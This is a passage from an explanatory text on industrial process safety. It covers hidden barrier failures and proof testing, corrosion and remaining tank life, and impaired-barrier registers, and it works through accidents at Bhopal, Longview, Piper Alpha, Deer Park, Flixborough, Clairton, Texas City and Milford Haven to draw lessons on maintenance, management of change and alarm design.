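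Somebody may instead have confused a water hose with a nitrogen hose while trying to pressurize the tank. Union Carbide thought this unlikely because the connections had different colors and sizes, but Macleod notes that about 150,000 British drivers a year put the wrong fuel in their cars. Water may also have seeped in during the six weeks when the tank had no nitrogen pressure. Bloch and Vaughen suspect that workers flushed the tank's own clogged vent valve, which would have put water right next to the tank.

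None of this is likely to be settled now. The Indian government kept outside investigators away from the site and key witnesses, and the few interviews they got came more than a year later. Union Carbide paid for the study that blamed sabotage, so its conclusion needs more support than circumstantial evidence. Anyone who blames the filter washing still has to account for the pressure calculation.

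According to Macleod, Union Carbide argued in its defense that no safety system can protect against a deliberate act. That may be true if the saboteur also disables the barriers, but nobody claims that a saboteur switched off the refrigeration, which would have slowed the reaction no matter who let the water in.

### How many people died

Estimates of the deaths at Bhopal differ by a factor of more than ten. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Methyl Isocyanate Storage Tank Temperature Runaway* gives an official toll of 2,153 and mentions unofficial estimates above 16,000. The French ministry reports that the state government confirmed 3,787 deaths, 2,259 of them immediate, and that other figures range from 5,000 to 25,000. For the immediate aftermath alone, JPT cites a book by a former Union Carbide employee for the commonly accepted number of 2,000, and Amnesty International for an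 estimate of up to 8,000.

The death counts differ partly because some stop after the first days, while others include people who died of their injuries years later. The immediate toll is also uncertain, because nobody knew how many people lived in the shantytown along the plant's wall.

### Barriers that fail without anyone noticing

At Bhopal, people had switched off or dismantled most of the barriers, so someone could in principle have listed the ones that were out of service. An idle barrier can also break without anyone touching it. Operators notice within minutes when a cooling pump stops, because the temperature rises. But a shutdown valve is open on every ordinary day, so if it rusts in that position, the fault stays hidden until an emergency or a test.

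When the supervisor at Bhopal started the scrubber's pumps during the release, the flow indicator did not move, although later evidence suggested that the caustic soda was flowing. The scrubber had been on standby for six weeks, and nobody could tell whether the pump or the indicator had failed.

A proof test is a periodic test meant to reveal hidden failures of this kind. How much protection it gives depends on how often people do it. Suppose a valve fails at a constant rate λ per year and workers test it every T years, repairing it at once if it has failed. Just after a test, the chance that the valve is broken is zero. It grows steadily, and just before the next test it is about λT. Emergencies can come at any time, so the figure that matters is the average over the interval, which is half of that:

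average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

If a valve has 0.01 failures a year and the company tests it yearly, its average probability of failing when needed is 0.01 × 1 / 2, or 0.005. Testing every five years instead raises that to 0.025. The same valve is then five times as likely to fail when needed, and it drops from safety integrity level 2 to level 1. A budget cut that lengthens the test interval can therefore weaken a barrier as much as buying a worse valve would.

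The formula assumes that a test finds every failure, but many tests miss some. A technician may send a false high-temperature signal to the logic and watch the valve begin to close. This test does not show whether the sensor can detect heat, or whether the valve would seal against full pressure. Any failure the test cannot find remains until someone replaces or overhauls the equipment.

Suppose yearly tests find 80% of failures and the valve stays in service for 20 years. The failures the tests find contribute 0.8 × 0.01 × 1 / 2, or 0.004. The rest go undetected for the valve's whole life, so they contribute 0.2 × 0.01 × 20 / 2, or 0.02. The total is about 0.024, almost as high as it would be with a perfect test every five years.

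| Testing over a 20-year life | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| Yearly, finds every failure | 0.005 |
| Every five years, finds every failure | 0.025 |
| Yearly, finds 80% | 0.024 |
| Twice a year, finds 80% | 0.022 |
| Yearly, finds 95% | About 0.010 |

Doubling the number of tests would barely lower the figure of 0.024. Making the test more realistic, for instance by heating the actual sensor and closing the valve all the way, cuts it by more than half. The figure is an average, and the risk rises as the valve ages. The valve starts with no undetectable failures, and after 20 years it has about a 4% chance of having one.

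Testing also reduces protection if workers have to disable the valve while the plant is running. If they do this for a week each year, the valve is unavailable for 7 days in 365, which adds about 0.019 to its probability of failure on demand, nearly four times the 0.005 from hidden failures. The formula covers only random breakdowns, so it doesn't account for someone disconnecting a barrier, which raises that probability to 1 whatever the barrier's test record.

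### Corrosion and remaining life

The walls of tanks and pipes can get thinner for years without leaking. Inspectors usually measure the wall's thickness with ultrasound. They hold a probe against the outside, and it sends a pulse of sound into the steel and times the echo from the inner surface. A thicker wall takes longer to return an echo. Inspectors can do this while the tank is full.

Engineers then compare the reading with the minimum thickness that can safely carry the load. The remaining life is the measured thickness minus the minimum thickness, divided by the yearly loss.

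If a tank wall was 12 millimeters thick in 2016 and is 10 millimeters thick in 2026, it has lost an average of 0.2 millimeters a year. If the minimum allowed thickness is 8 millimeters, the remaining life is (10 − 8) / 0.2, or 10 years. A common rule is to inspect again within half that time, in case the estimate is wrong.

An estimate of a tank's remaining life based on its average wall thickness is wrong if the wall thins unevenly. An average of 10 millimeters might come from nine readings of 10.2 and one of 8.2. The wall at the thin spot has lost 3.8 millimeters in ten years, or 0.38 a year. At that rate, it will lose the 0.2 millimeters it has left above the minimum thickness in about six months. Even an inspector who uses the lowest reading can miss the thinnest spot, since it may lie between the places where the probe touched. This is one reason to empty a tank and inspect it from the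 inside, where people can see pits and grooves directly.

The loss can also be uneven over time. If the mill started using a hotter or more corrosive liquid in 2022, the whole 2 millimeters may have been lost in the last four years. In that case the rate is 0.5 millimeters a year, and the remaining life is four years instead of ten. Two measurements taken ten years apart would be the same either way. Measuring more often helps up to a point, but if the instrument is accurate only to about 0.2 millimeters, the difference between readings a year apart may be nothing but error.

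The minimum wall thickness depends on what the tank holds. The liquid's pressure on the wall increases roughly in proportion to depth, so it is greatest at the bottom. A company that finds a thin lower wall and can't repair it yet can reduce the load, for example by keeping the tank half full.

### The tank at Longview

On May 26, 2026, a storage tank failed at the Nippon Dynawave Packaging pulp and paper mill in Longview, Washington. It released about 900,000 gallons of white liquor at about 200 °F. Mills use this caustic liquid to turn wood chips into pulp. The wave knocked down walls and reached the Columbia River. Eleven employees died and three suffered serious injuries.

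The mill had known for ten months that the tank wall was thin. In July 2025 inspectors measured it from the outside with ultrasound and found that large areas had thinned below the calculated minimum. *Fatal WA Mill Tank Failure Investigation Update* (gHale, 2026) reports that these areas were in the lower part of the tank. The contractor recommended an internal inspection and repairs. It judged that without repairs the tank was "[n]ot fit for continued service", with a high likelihood and consequence of failure, according to the Chemical Safety Board's statement in PaperAge's *CSB Says White Liquor Tank at Nippon Dynawave Mill Needed Repair* (2026). The mill had the outside inspected again in October 2025 and February 2026, with similar results, but did not inspect the inside, repair the wall or take the tank out of service.

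On the morning of the accident, a process upset stopped white liquor from flowing out of the tank, but more kept coming in. Processing Magazine's *CSB finds tank-wall thinning preceded deadly Washington mill failure* reports that the tank was about 90% full by 6:22 a.m. It failed at about 7:09. A high level puts the most load on the lower wall, where the inspectors had found the thinning.

The remaining-life formula worked here, since it gives a negative number for a wall that is already below the minimum. The Board has not yet explained why the mill kept using the tank. Minimum thicknesses normally include a safety margin, so a wall slightly below the minimum may hold for some time. People at the mill may have taken each month without a leak as a sign that the contractor had been too cautious, but that is a guess until investigators publish the interviews.

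The Board's update of August 28, 2026, does not give a final cause, although the thinning is the most obvious possibility. The Board is still examining how the tank failed, the mill's maintenance, the industry's standards and why nobody at least reduced the level in the tank. In June it expected to publish its final report in 12 to 18 months, or some time in 2027, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Longview paper mill implosion*. Washington's Department of Labor and Industries is separately investigating whether the company broke safety rules. By law it has 180 days to do so, until late November 2026. Its inspectors had visited the mill six times since 2016, but none of those visits covered this tank.

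### How postponed repairs add up

Like the tank, a drain valve at Longview was overdue for repair. In April 2026 a worker trying to close it backed into a sinkhole full of scalding paper pulp. The valve had not closed properly for more than a year, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Before chemical spill, WA reviewed different Nippon tank that could explode*. After a complaint about a valve on an ammonia tank, the company did take that tank offline and repair it.

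Postponing a repair often looks sensible when a manager considers that decision on its own. Stopping the plant for the work costs money now, and the chance of an accident in the next month is small. The same is true a month later. A repair that needs a shutdown waits for the next planned one, and if managers shorten that shutdown to save money, the repair waits for the one after.

Backlogs also grow when faults appear faster than the crew can fix them. If a plant develops 20 new faults a month and its crew can fix 18, it has 24 more unrepaired faults at the end of a year. The crew then spends more time on emergencies and less on inspections and tests, and the faults those would have caught turn into more emergencies. The Bhopal plant was losing money, and a 1983 cost-cutting program reduced staffing, maintenance and training. Macleod adds that its managers underestimated the danger of the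 stored MIC once the production unit had closed.

Risk grows faster than the number of postponed repairs. Suppose three independent barriers each fail on 1 in 10 demands. Together they let through 1 demand in 1,000. With one barrier out for repair, they let through 1 in 100, and with two out, 1 in 10. With all three out, every demand leads to an accident. This could happen if three managers each postponed one repair, believing the other two barriers still worked.

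Something like this may have happened at Bhopal. JPT suggests that different people made the decisions at different times, and that perhaps no one knew all the safeguards were out of service.

### A register of impaired barriers

A plant can prevent this by keeping one list of every barrier in the plant that is broken, bypassed, overdue for a test or out for maintenance. Anyone who approves another bypass needs access to the list, and each entry needs to include limits on how the plant may operate until the problem is fixed. An entry for the refrigeration at Bhopal might have looked like this, with invented limits and dates.

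| What the entry must state | Example |
|---|---|
| The barrier and the accident it guards against | Refrigeration of tank 610; a runaway reaction after contamination |
| What is wrong, and since when | The circulation pump's seal failed on January 9 |
| Other impaired barriers against the same accident | The temperature alarm, which now sounds constantly |
| Temporary protection, and who provides it | An alarm reset to just above the current temperature; a named operator who logs the temperature every hour |
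| The limit on operation | No new MIC goes into the tank, and the stock stays below 10 tons |
| The date the permission ends, and what happens then | January 23; if the refrigeration is not running, the crew uses up the MIC |
| Who approved it | The plant manager and a safety engineer who does not answer for production |
| The test that closes the entry | The tank stays at 0 °C for a day, and the alarm sounds at 11 °C |

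The end date matters most because it makes the plant stop unless someone can justify continuing. Otherwise the plant keeps running until someone decides to stop it, and that person has to justify the cost. Longview's managers already had the information in three written inspection reports. An entry written in July 2025 could have capped the tank's level immediately and set a date for taking the tank out of service.

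The register also needs rules about combinations of barriers that are out of service. A plant might run for two weeks without its flare or without its scrubber, but it should not run with both out of service. For each possible major accident, engineers can decide in advance which barriers must be working for the hazardous material to stay on the site, so that operators don't have to work this out while dealing with a fault.

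People can still undermine a fault register by leaving out a fault because recording it would stop production, or by renewing an entry every month until nobody reads it. A company can require a new measurement for each renewal and send the second renewal to someone more senior. It also has to make repairs quickly enough that honest reporting does not shut the plant every week.

A plant can remain dangerous after production stops because hazardous stock is still there. After the accident at Bhopal, a neighboring tank still held methyl isocyanate. *Report on Scientific Studies on the Factors Related to Bhopal Toxic Gas* (Varadarajan, Doraiswamy and colleagues, 1985) describes this remaining stock as a serious hazard in itself. On December 16 the authorities restarted the pesticide unit, under heavy precautions, to use up the stock, which was gone by December 22.

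## Controlling maintenance work and changes to the plant

Repairs are dangerous, and so is putting them off. To fix a pipe or a pump, a crew usually has to open equipment that normally holds hazardous material, and for a few hours it relies on valves, drains and paperwork to keep that material out. Changing the plant is also risky, because engineers studied the hazards and sized the relief valves for the plant as it was before the change, and their conclusions may no longer be right.

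### How to open a pipe

Suppose a crew has to replace a leaking seal in the pump that feeds liquid B to the reactor described earlier.

Operators first isolate the pump by closing the valves on both sides, locking them shut, and locking off the motor's electricity. Closed valves can leak, so for toxic material operators may also block the pipe with a solid steel plate called a blind, which they bolt in at a flange, the rim where two sections of pipe join. A sound, well-fitted blind blocks the pipe more reliably than a valve does. But someone has to open the pipe to insert it, and while they do, only the valves protect them.

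The operators then drain the pump, flush it and check that it is empty. If they open a drain and nothing comes out, either the pump is empty or the drain is blocked, so they need a second sign, such as a pressure gauge reading or flushing gas blowing out of the drain.

The crew also has to know which pump to open. Plants often have two identical pumps side by side, and the spare may be running while the other is out of service. A mark on the pump is more reliable than a description of its location.

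A permit is a written agreement between the people who run the plant and the people who do the work. It lists the equipment, the job, the hazards, the isolation and the protective gear, and it expires at a stated time. It may include hold points, where the crew must stop until a particular person arrives.

If the job runs past the end of a shift, the outgoing shift needs to tell the next one which permits are open and what is missing from the plant. When the work is done, the crew removes the blinds, refits every part, accounts for its tools and tests for leaks before the operators take the pump back. If nobody checks inside equipment before closing it, things can be left behind, as the work lights were in the drum at Plaquemine.

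### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. Two pumps, A and B, sent condensate (a flammable liquid that separates from natural gas) into a pipeline to shore. A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen, which reported in 1990, worked out the most likely course of events on July 6, 1988.

The day shift had taken pump A out of service for an overhaul that had not yet begun. Under a separate permit, contractors had removed the pump's relief valve for testing. They could not refit it that evening, so they covered the open pipe with a steel plate and suspended the permit until the next day.

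At about 9:45 p.m. pump B stopped and would not restart. The night shift needed one of the pumps to keep production going. They knew about the overhaul permit, but that work had not started, so it was reasonable to think they could use pump A. They did not know that its relief valve was missing. Nobody had told them at the handover, the suspended permit was in a different office, and they could not see the plate from the pump. When they started pump A, condensate leaked past the plate and exploded at about 10:00. The fires killed 167 people, including two rescuers.

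Nobody recovered the pump or the plate from the seabed, so the inquiry relied heavily on survivors' testimony and alarm records. Its account is an inference that fits this evidence well.

Both permits were accurate, but each described only one job, and nobody had a document that described everything wrong with pump A. Keeping all the permits for a pump together would have helped. A lock that only the relief valve crew could remove would have been better still, because the night shift would have had to find the crew before starting the pump.

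The platform's operator, Occidental, already had warning of weaknesses in the permits and shift handovers from an accident that killed a contract worker on Piper Alpha in September 1987. The 1988 disaster led Britain to require a safety case for every offshore installation.

### The wrong flange at Deer Park

On October 10, 2024, a maintenance crew at the PEMEX Deer Park refinery in Texas opened the wrong pipe and released more than 27,000 pounds of hydrogen sulfide, which killed two contract workers. The gas can kill almost instantly at concentrations above 1,000 parts per million. This account comes from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Hydrogen Sulfide Release at PEMEX Deer Park Refinery* (2026).

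The unit had two identical sets of equipment, numbered 6 and 7. Set 7 was running while set 6 was shut down for maintenance, and the crew's job was to remove 15 blinds from set 6's pipes. Operators had hung tags directly on 14 of the blinds. The last was hard to reach, so they hung its tag on the railing of the platform above, where the crew did not see it. The drawing did not help the crew find this blind either, because it showed the blind on a pipe connected to nothing.

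The crew had spent the previous days in a neighboring unit where red locking devices marked the blinds, so they looked for one here. They found one on the set 7 pipe, five feet from the flange they were supposed to open. Operators had isolated and drained the correct pipe, but not the one the crew opened.

An operator should have been there to catch the mistake. One permit covered all 15 blinds, although only the last two were on pipes that might still hold hydrogen sulfide. It included the words "Ops present for each break", meaning each opening of the pipe, but the foreman thought this applied only to the first opening of the day. The operator had checked the first 13 locations that morning and meant to come back for the other two, but he was called to other duties. At about 3:30 p.m. he briefed his replacement and went home.

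The crew also thought the whole unit was shut down, like the one they had come from. The foreman knew it wasn't, but the workers told investigators that nobody had told them.

The workers could not smell the leak because their masks supplied clean air, and refinery policy allowed them to take off their gas detectors while wearing the masks. They kept loosening bolts until the flange burst open at 4:23 p.m. One of them died near the top of a ladder 30 feet away. The other man who died was working in the neighboring unit, about 250 feet downwind. Someone had ticked the permit's box for conflicting work nearby, but nobody had filled in the form for assessing it.

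The refinery already had a better way to identify pipes. Before workers cut into a pipe, they had to wrap orange tape around the exact spot, and both an operator and the cutting crew had to sign the tape. This rule did not apply to opening flanges. Since the accident, the refinery has required an operator and the worker doing the job to sign a tag hung directly on the blind.

Opening the wrong equipment is a fairly common mistake. In February 2025, contractors at a refinery in Martinez, California, opened the wrong flange and started a fire that lasted three days and caused an estimated $924 million in damage, according to Chemical Processing. In May, a worker in Freeport, Texas, opened a pipe full of liquid chlorine. The paperwork there named the right part, but operators had drained and tagged an identical one. If the operator and the workers had taken the paperwork to the equipment together,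 they would probably have noticed that the tagged part was not the one named.

### Flixborough and the management of change

At the chemical works in Flixborough, England, hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, flowed under pressure through six large reactors in a row. In March 1974 workers found a long crack in the fifth reactor. Managers decided to remove that reactor and connect the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe.

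The openings on those two reactors were 28 inches wide, but the widest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. The openings were also at different heights, so the pipe needed two bends. Workers drew the design in chalk on the workshop floor, joined the pipe to the reactors with flexible bellows and rested it on scaffolding.

Nobody calculated the forces on the pipe. At the operating pressure of about 125 pounds per square inch, the force across a 28-inch opening is roughly 77,000 pounds (125 times its area of 616 square inches). The forces at the two ends of a straight pipe line up, but in this pipe they did not, so they tended to twist it and bend the bellows. Plant staff tested the pipe at about 130 pounds per square inch, although the relief valves would not open until about 156.

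The pipe gave way on June 1, after two months, and the escaping cyclohexane exploded. The explosion killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room, according to a summary in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Coke Oven Gas Explosion at U.S. Steel Clairton Coke Works* (2026). It was a Saturday, so the offices were nearly empty. The official inquiry blamed the temporary pipe, though some engineers have argued that a smaller pipe failed first.

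The managers at Flixborough treated the bypass as a plumbing job. Management of change is meant to make people stop and review such a job, in roughly these steps:

1. Someone recognizes that the job is a change and writes down what will change, why, and the technical reasons to think it will work.
2. People with the right knowledge review its effect on the hazards, the relief valves and the neighboring equipment. At Flixborough this needed a mechanical engineer, but the works engineer had left months earlier and the company had not replaced him.
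3. A manager with the authority to refuse decides whether to approve it. If the change is temporary, the approval includes an end date.
4. Staff update the drawings, procedures and inspection lists, and train the people affected.
5. Before startup, someone compares the finished work with what the manager approved.
6. On the end date, workers restore the original arrangement, or the plant stops using the temporary one. An extension needs a fresh review, because a support that is adequate for a week may not be adequate for a year.

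A plant could not function if every new bolt needed a management-of-change review, so OSHA exempts a "replacement in kind", which it defines as one that satisfies the design specification. People therefore need to check the new part against that specification, not just against the old part.

| Replacement | Is it a change? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A gasket of the same size, material and rating | No | It meets the specification |
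| A gasket of the same size in another material | Yes, unless the specification allows it | The liquid may attack it |
| A pump with the same flow but a higher maximum pressure | Yes | It could overload the pipe if someone closes a valve downstream |
| The same model of relief valve on a reactor with a new recipe | Yes | The new reaction may produce more gas |
| A new version of an AI model that controls a valve | Yes | It may act differently in the same situation |

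If nobody can find the specification, it is safer to treat the replacement as a change. An exact replacement also preserves whatever was wrong with the original.

### Water washing at Clairton

The Clairton Coke Works in Pennsylvania bakes coal into coke for making steel. The ovens produce a toxic, flammable gas, which the plant pipes back to them as fuel. On July 8, 2025, an employee found gas leaking from a cracked valve. The company patched it, set up fans to blow away any further leaks and planned to replace the valve on August 19. This was a sensible way to handle a temporary repair because it had an end date, but two people died during preparations for the replacement.

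To replace the cracked valve, workers first had to shut off the gas with a larger valve upstream. Tarry deposits sometimes stopped such valves from closing fully, and the plant then had to cancel or extend the job. Steam did not always clear the tar, so for at least three years employees had also washed valves with pressurized water. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the company had no written procedure for washing them this way.

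The valve had two parallel gates, and a pump fed water into the space between them through a port at the bottom. While the gates were open, the water could run off along the pipe. On August 11 a crew lowered the gates until they were closed or nearly closed, with the pump still running, so the water had nowhere to go. Nobody had fitted a pressure gauge. The valve was rated for 50 pounds per square inch and the pump could produce far more, so the pressure rose until the valve broke open.

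The valve was made of cast iron in 1953. Investigators found no significant corrosion and no earlier cracks, so its age alone does not explain the failure. Cast iron is brittle and tends to break suddenly, and many safety guides warn against using it for flammable gas. A steel valve might have held longer, but the pump might have broken that too.

The company estimated that only about 19 pounds of gas escaped before the explosion, far less than at Deer Park. The explosion killed two employees and injured 11 other people, five of them seriously. Two control rooms and a break room stood less than 20 feet directly above the gas pipes, and none of them could withstand an explosion. The damage to these rooms caused both deaths and two of the serious injuries. The company had never studied whether the rooms were in a safe place, because it believed the rules did not require it to. The Board, however,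 considers the gas system potentially covered by OSHA's standard, which applies to 10,000 pounds or more of flammable gas. The company had reported that the site might hold up to 2.5 million pounds. An existing fire-safety standard for cleaning gas pipes recommends sending everyone else out of the area during the washing, which would have been cheaper than moving the rooms.

On July 28, nine company employees and supervisors and three contractors met to approve a step-by-step procedure for replacing the valve. The procedure did not mention washing the valve, and none of the people who later washed it were at the meeting. The cleaning contractor did its own hazard check on the day of the washing, which covered the usual risks to its workers but not the pressure in the valve.

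A member of the Board, quoted in Plant Services, attributed the accident to "workers routinely performing a task incorrectly over a period of years". That seems unfair to the workers. A supervisor ordered the washing, and management had approved another procedure that mentioned high-pressure water without explaining how to use it.

### Shutting down is a change too

Catalyst Refiners recovered silver from used catalyst in Institute, West Virginia, the same community as the Bayer plant. By April 2026 it had stopped production and was clearing the site, aiming to finish by June 5. Most of the equipment was already gone, but the site was still dangerous.

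Three chemicals remained, including nitric acid and a sulfur compound that helped remove silver from wastewater. The compound's safety data sheet warned against mixing it with strong acids. During normal operation, a tank neutralized any acid in the wastewater before it reached the equipment where workers added the sulfur compound. On April 22, employees disposing of the chemicals pumped the sulfur compound into a tank upstream of that step, then began adding the nitric acid to the same tank. A fog formed, and responders later detected hydrogen sulfide.

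Two employees who had not been involved in the disposal died after walking toward the tank. One of them collapsed while pulling an unconscious supervisor away. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Toxic Hydrogen Sulfide Release at Catalyst Refiners, Inc* (2026), the company had no written procedure for the disposal and did not provide personal gas monitors. Workers said they no longer had to wear respirators once production stopped. At least three of the four respirators investigators found had only dust filters, which would not have stopped the gas.

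The Board is still investigating, so its account may change. But anyone reviewing the shutdown as a change would have had to check which chemicals might now come into contact, and would have found the answer in the data sheet.

### Do permits and reviews make work safer?

Workers often complain that permits and reviews produce little but paperwork. At the Deer Park refinery, for example, an operator told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that the box for conflicting work "gets checked a lot without people even thinking about it". The refinery had also set up audits of its permits but did not carry them out as planned.

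More forms can make this worse. An operator who has two hours to issue the day's permits can spend 12 minutes on each of 10 permits, but only three minutes on each of 40. The Board thinks a separate permit for the two hydrogen sulfide blinds would probably have prevented the accident, because the operator would have had to come back to issue it. I find that convincing, but 15 permits for 15 blinds would not necessarily have been better still, because an extra permit is useful where the hazard changes.

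There is little statistical evidence either way. The Board cites hospitals that adopted a set of measures against operating on the wrong part of the body, including marking patients consistently. The number of cases with an identifiable risk of such a mistake fell by 46% at scheduling, 63% before surgery and 51% in the operating room. These reductions are large, but they are in risky cases rather than wrong operations, and the hospitals had chosen to take part. The Board also says that people who call to have buried pipes marked before they dig have a 99% chance of avoiding an accident. Without the figure for people who don't call, we can conclude very little from this.

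At Clairton, Catalyst Refiners and Deer Park, what people did differed from what managers thought they were doing. Managers can look for that gap by going to watch the work. The accidents do not show that there was too much procedure or too little. Clairton and Catalyst Refiners had no written procedure for the fatal task, while Deer Park had several good rules that people did not follow or did not know about.

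In a field check, someone who does not supervise the job asks the worker, just before work starts, to point to the equipment, explain how they know it is empty, and say what would make them stop, all without prompting. The observer then compares the answers and the work with the permit and procedure. At Deer Park, a crew asked to point to the equipment would have pointed to the wrong flange while it was still closed.

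If one job in ten departs from its procedure, checking 20 jobs at random has about an 88% chance of finding at least one departure. If only one in 200 does, the chance is only about 10%, so it makes sense to direct more of the checks to jobs that could kill someone. People also tend to be more careful when someone is watching, so checks that find no departures may make compliance look better than it is.

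A review that starts from written procedures would miss work that has none. At Clairton, a manager could have started from the contractor's invoices and asked what the pump trucks were for. A ban on washing the valves with water would not have been enough, because employees had used water when steam failed, and the valves would still not have closed. The company needed either a safe way to wash the valves, with a limit on the pump's pressure, or valves that it could close without washing.

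## Giving operators displays, alarms and automation they can understand

When a plant's automatic controls don't correct a disturbance, someone in a control room usually has to notice it, work out the cause and act. Operators may sit hundreds of feet from the equipment, so they depend on their screens and alarms. At the Texas City refinery in 2005, almost everything the operator could see suggested that the liquid level in a distillation tower was safe, when the tower was in fact overfilling.

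### Texas City from the control room

The operator at the control board on March 23 had six years' experience and took over a startup that the night shift had partly completed. A colleague in a smaller control room near the equipment had begun filling the distillation tower and then stopped, although the startup procedure did not provide for stopping partway. He left about an hour early without recording which steps he had completed. According to the CSB, the logbook entry read "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." Raffinate, or "raff", was the liquid the tower separated, and packing meant filling.

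The day crew then misunderstood one another about which storage tanks were full. The board operator believed he should not send the heavy liquid from the bottom of the tower to storage, so he closed its outlet valve. At 9:51 a.m. the crew resumed pumping feed into the tower.

The level gauge covered only a 5-foot span near the bottom of the 170-foot tower. It measured how strongly the liquid buoyed up a submerged weight. Once the liquid covered the weight completely, any further rise in level did not change the reading. The furnace then heated the liquid, which became less dense and supported the weight less, so the reading fell. Out-of-date data sheets had probably also led technicians to calibrate the gauge for the wrong liquid density.

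| Time | Level on the screen (feet) | Actual level (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 9:51 a.m. | 8.9 | About 13 |
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.7 | 67 |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 | 98 |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8.0 | 140 |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 | 158 |

The falling level did not surprise the operator, because in his experience it dropped as the tower warmed up and liquid moved into other equipment. One high-level alarm had been on since 3:09 a.m., but it meant little to the operators because they routinely filled the tower past the level that triggered it. A second alarm, on a separate switch, never sounded, which he took as confirmation that the level had dropped. Nobody had told the operators at what level it should sound, so the night shift had not noticed that it was broken. The tower's small window for checking the level by eye had been too dirty to use for several years.

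The procedure called for the gauge to read 50%, but operators usually ran well above that because if the level fell too low, the furnace could lose its flow of liquid and shut down automatically, halting the startup. The tower had no automatic shutdown for a high level.

### What a balance of flows would have shown

The operator could have discovered the problem without a working level gauge. Feed was entering the tower at 20,000 barrels a day. The outlet meter was also wrong, showing about 4,100 barrels a day leaving when the valve was shut. Even an operator who trusted that reading could have subtracted it from the feed rate and found that the unit was gaining 15,900 barrels a day, or about 660 an hour.

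The CSB's figures for the first 85 minutes imply that the level was rising by about 38 feet an hour. Using the false outlet reading, the operator would have estimated about 30 feet an hour, fast enough for the level to pass through the gauge's whole range in ten minutes. The level could not have been falling steadily unless the extra liquid was going somewhere else, and the night shift had already filled the pipes and heat exchangers around the tower.

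The control system showed the flow in and the flow out on different screens and did not calculate the difference. The operators' training had not covered how to calculate it. The operator on shift was also running two other units, and BP estimated that the three together took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift in normal operation, without the extra work of a startup. The only supervisor with experience of the unit left at 10:47 because of a family emergency, and nobody replaced him.

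At 12:41 p.m. the pressure jumped. The crew blamed overheating, which had caused high pressure in earlier startups, and vented some gas. The operator became concerned that no heavy liquid was leaving, and he began opening the outlet valve a minute later. Liquid began flowing out at 12:59, but it was hot, and it warmed the incoming feed as it passed through a heat exchanger. The tower now held less liquid, but the liquid expanded and began to boil, and at 1:14 it spilled over the top. The high-level alarm on the drum that received the overflow was also broken, so the operator still thought he was dealing with trapped gas. Nobody stopped the feed before the explosion six minutes later.

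The operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and was sleeping five to six hours a night. The CSB thinks fatigue made the crew focus on the pressure instead of asking what was causing it. This is plausible, but a rested operator might have made the same mistake, given how many instrument readings fit what he believed.

BP emphasized the staff's role more. EHS Today's *BP* (2005) reports that the company's final investigation named their failure to follow procedures as a critical factor. By then BP had fired several employees, according to EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast*. They had departed from the startup procedure, but so had the crews in most of the 19 startups over the previous five years. The firings did not remove the reasons crews departed from it. In December 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, overfilled another tower while its outlet was shut and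 its newly installed level gauge was not working.

### Milford Haven and alarm floods

The accident at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on July 24, 1994, was much like Texas City's, except that operators had far too many alarms instead of too few. After a storm disturbed the refinery, staff shut down every unit but one. *Explosion et incendies Raffinerie Texaco*, a summary by the Belgian government's Direction risques chimiques, describes how a low-level alarm in that unit led several valves to close. One of them did not reopen when the level recovered, but the control room display showed it as open, misleading operators much as the valve light had at Three Mile Island. Liquid filled a distillation tower for several hours and eventually reached the flare system, where a pipe broke and the escaping hydrocarbons exploded.

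In the last 11 minutes before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, two operators received 275 alarms, an average of one every 2.4 seconds. Their screens did not help them understand what was happening beyond the alarms, because the displays lacked the necessary overviews of the process, according to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*.

In 1997, British investigators recommended that control systems show an overview of the process and, where appropriate, a balance of flows, and that an automatic device stop the feed to an overfilling tower. They addressed these lessons to the whole industry, including BP. Eight years later, BP's tower at Texas City had none of these three features.

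An alarm flood is a burst of alarms too fast for the operator to handle. IChemE (the Institution of Chemical Engineers) gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example, and considers the flood over when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The best-known guide to alarm design is EEMUA 191, from EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment. Its latest edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* lists the guide's recommended limits and reports that operators received 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift during an incident at an Esso plant.

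| Situation | Alarms in ten minutes |
|---|---|
| Recommended average in steady operation | No more than 1 |
| Recommended limit just after a major upset | Fewer than 10 |
| Esso plant, average over the shift | About 118 |
| Milford Haven, last 11 minutes | About 250 |

An operator who needs a minute to read an alarm, find its cause and respond can barely keep up with ten alarms in ten minutes, and has no time to think about how they are connected. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm System Management*, a page of advice for engineers, mentions an unnamed study that found operators overloaded at 20 alarms an hour, or about three in ten minutes. If that is right, operators can tolerate ten alarms in ten minutes only for a short time.

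### How to reduce the number of alarms

Adding an alarm to a computerized control system costs almost nothing, so plants accumulate them. To follow EEMUA 191, many plants would have to cut their alarms by about 90%, according to the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016).

A review team usually goes through the alarms one by one. The main test, from HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, is whether each alarm has a defined response and leaves enough time to carry it out. The team then ranks each alarm by how bad the consequences would be and how soon the operator must act. For the reactor from earlier sections, where operators slowly add liquid B to a cooled vessel, part of the review might look like this (the times are invented).

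| Event | What the operator should do | Time available | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vessel passes 85 °C | Stop the feed and open the cooling fully | 10 minutes | High priority |
| The cooling pump stops | Start the spare pump | 20 minutes | Medium priority |
| The storage tank for B runs low | Order a delivery | A day | Low priority |
| The feed pump stops | Find out why, but only if the batch is unfinished | 30 minutes | Medium priority during the feed; no alarm afterward |
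| A valve reaches the position the controller chose | Nothing | – | Record it in a log, with no alarm |

Ranking alarms by priority is useful only if most alarms get a low rank. At Milford Haven, most alarms were ranked high priority, so the operators could not use the ranking to decide what to do first.

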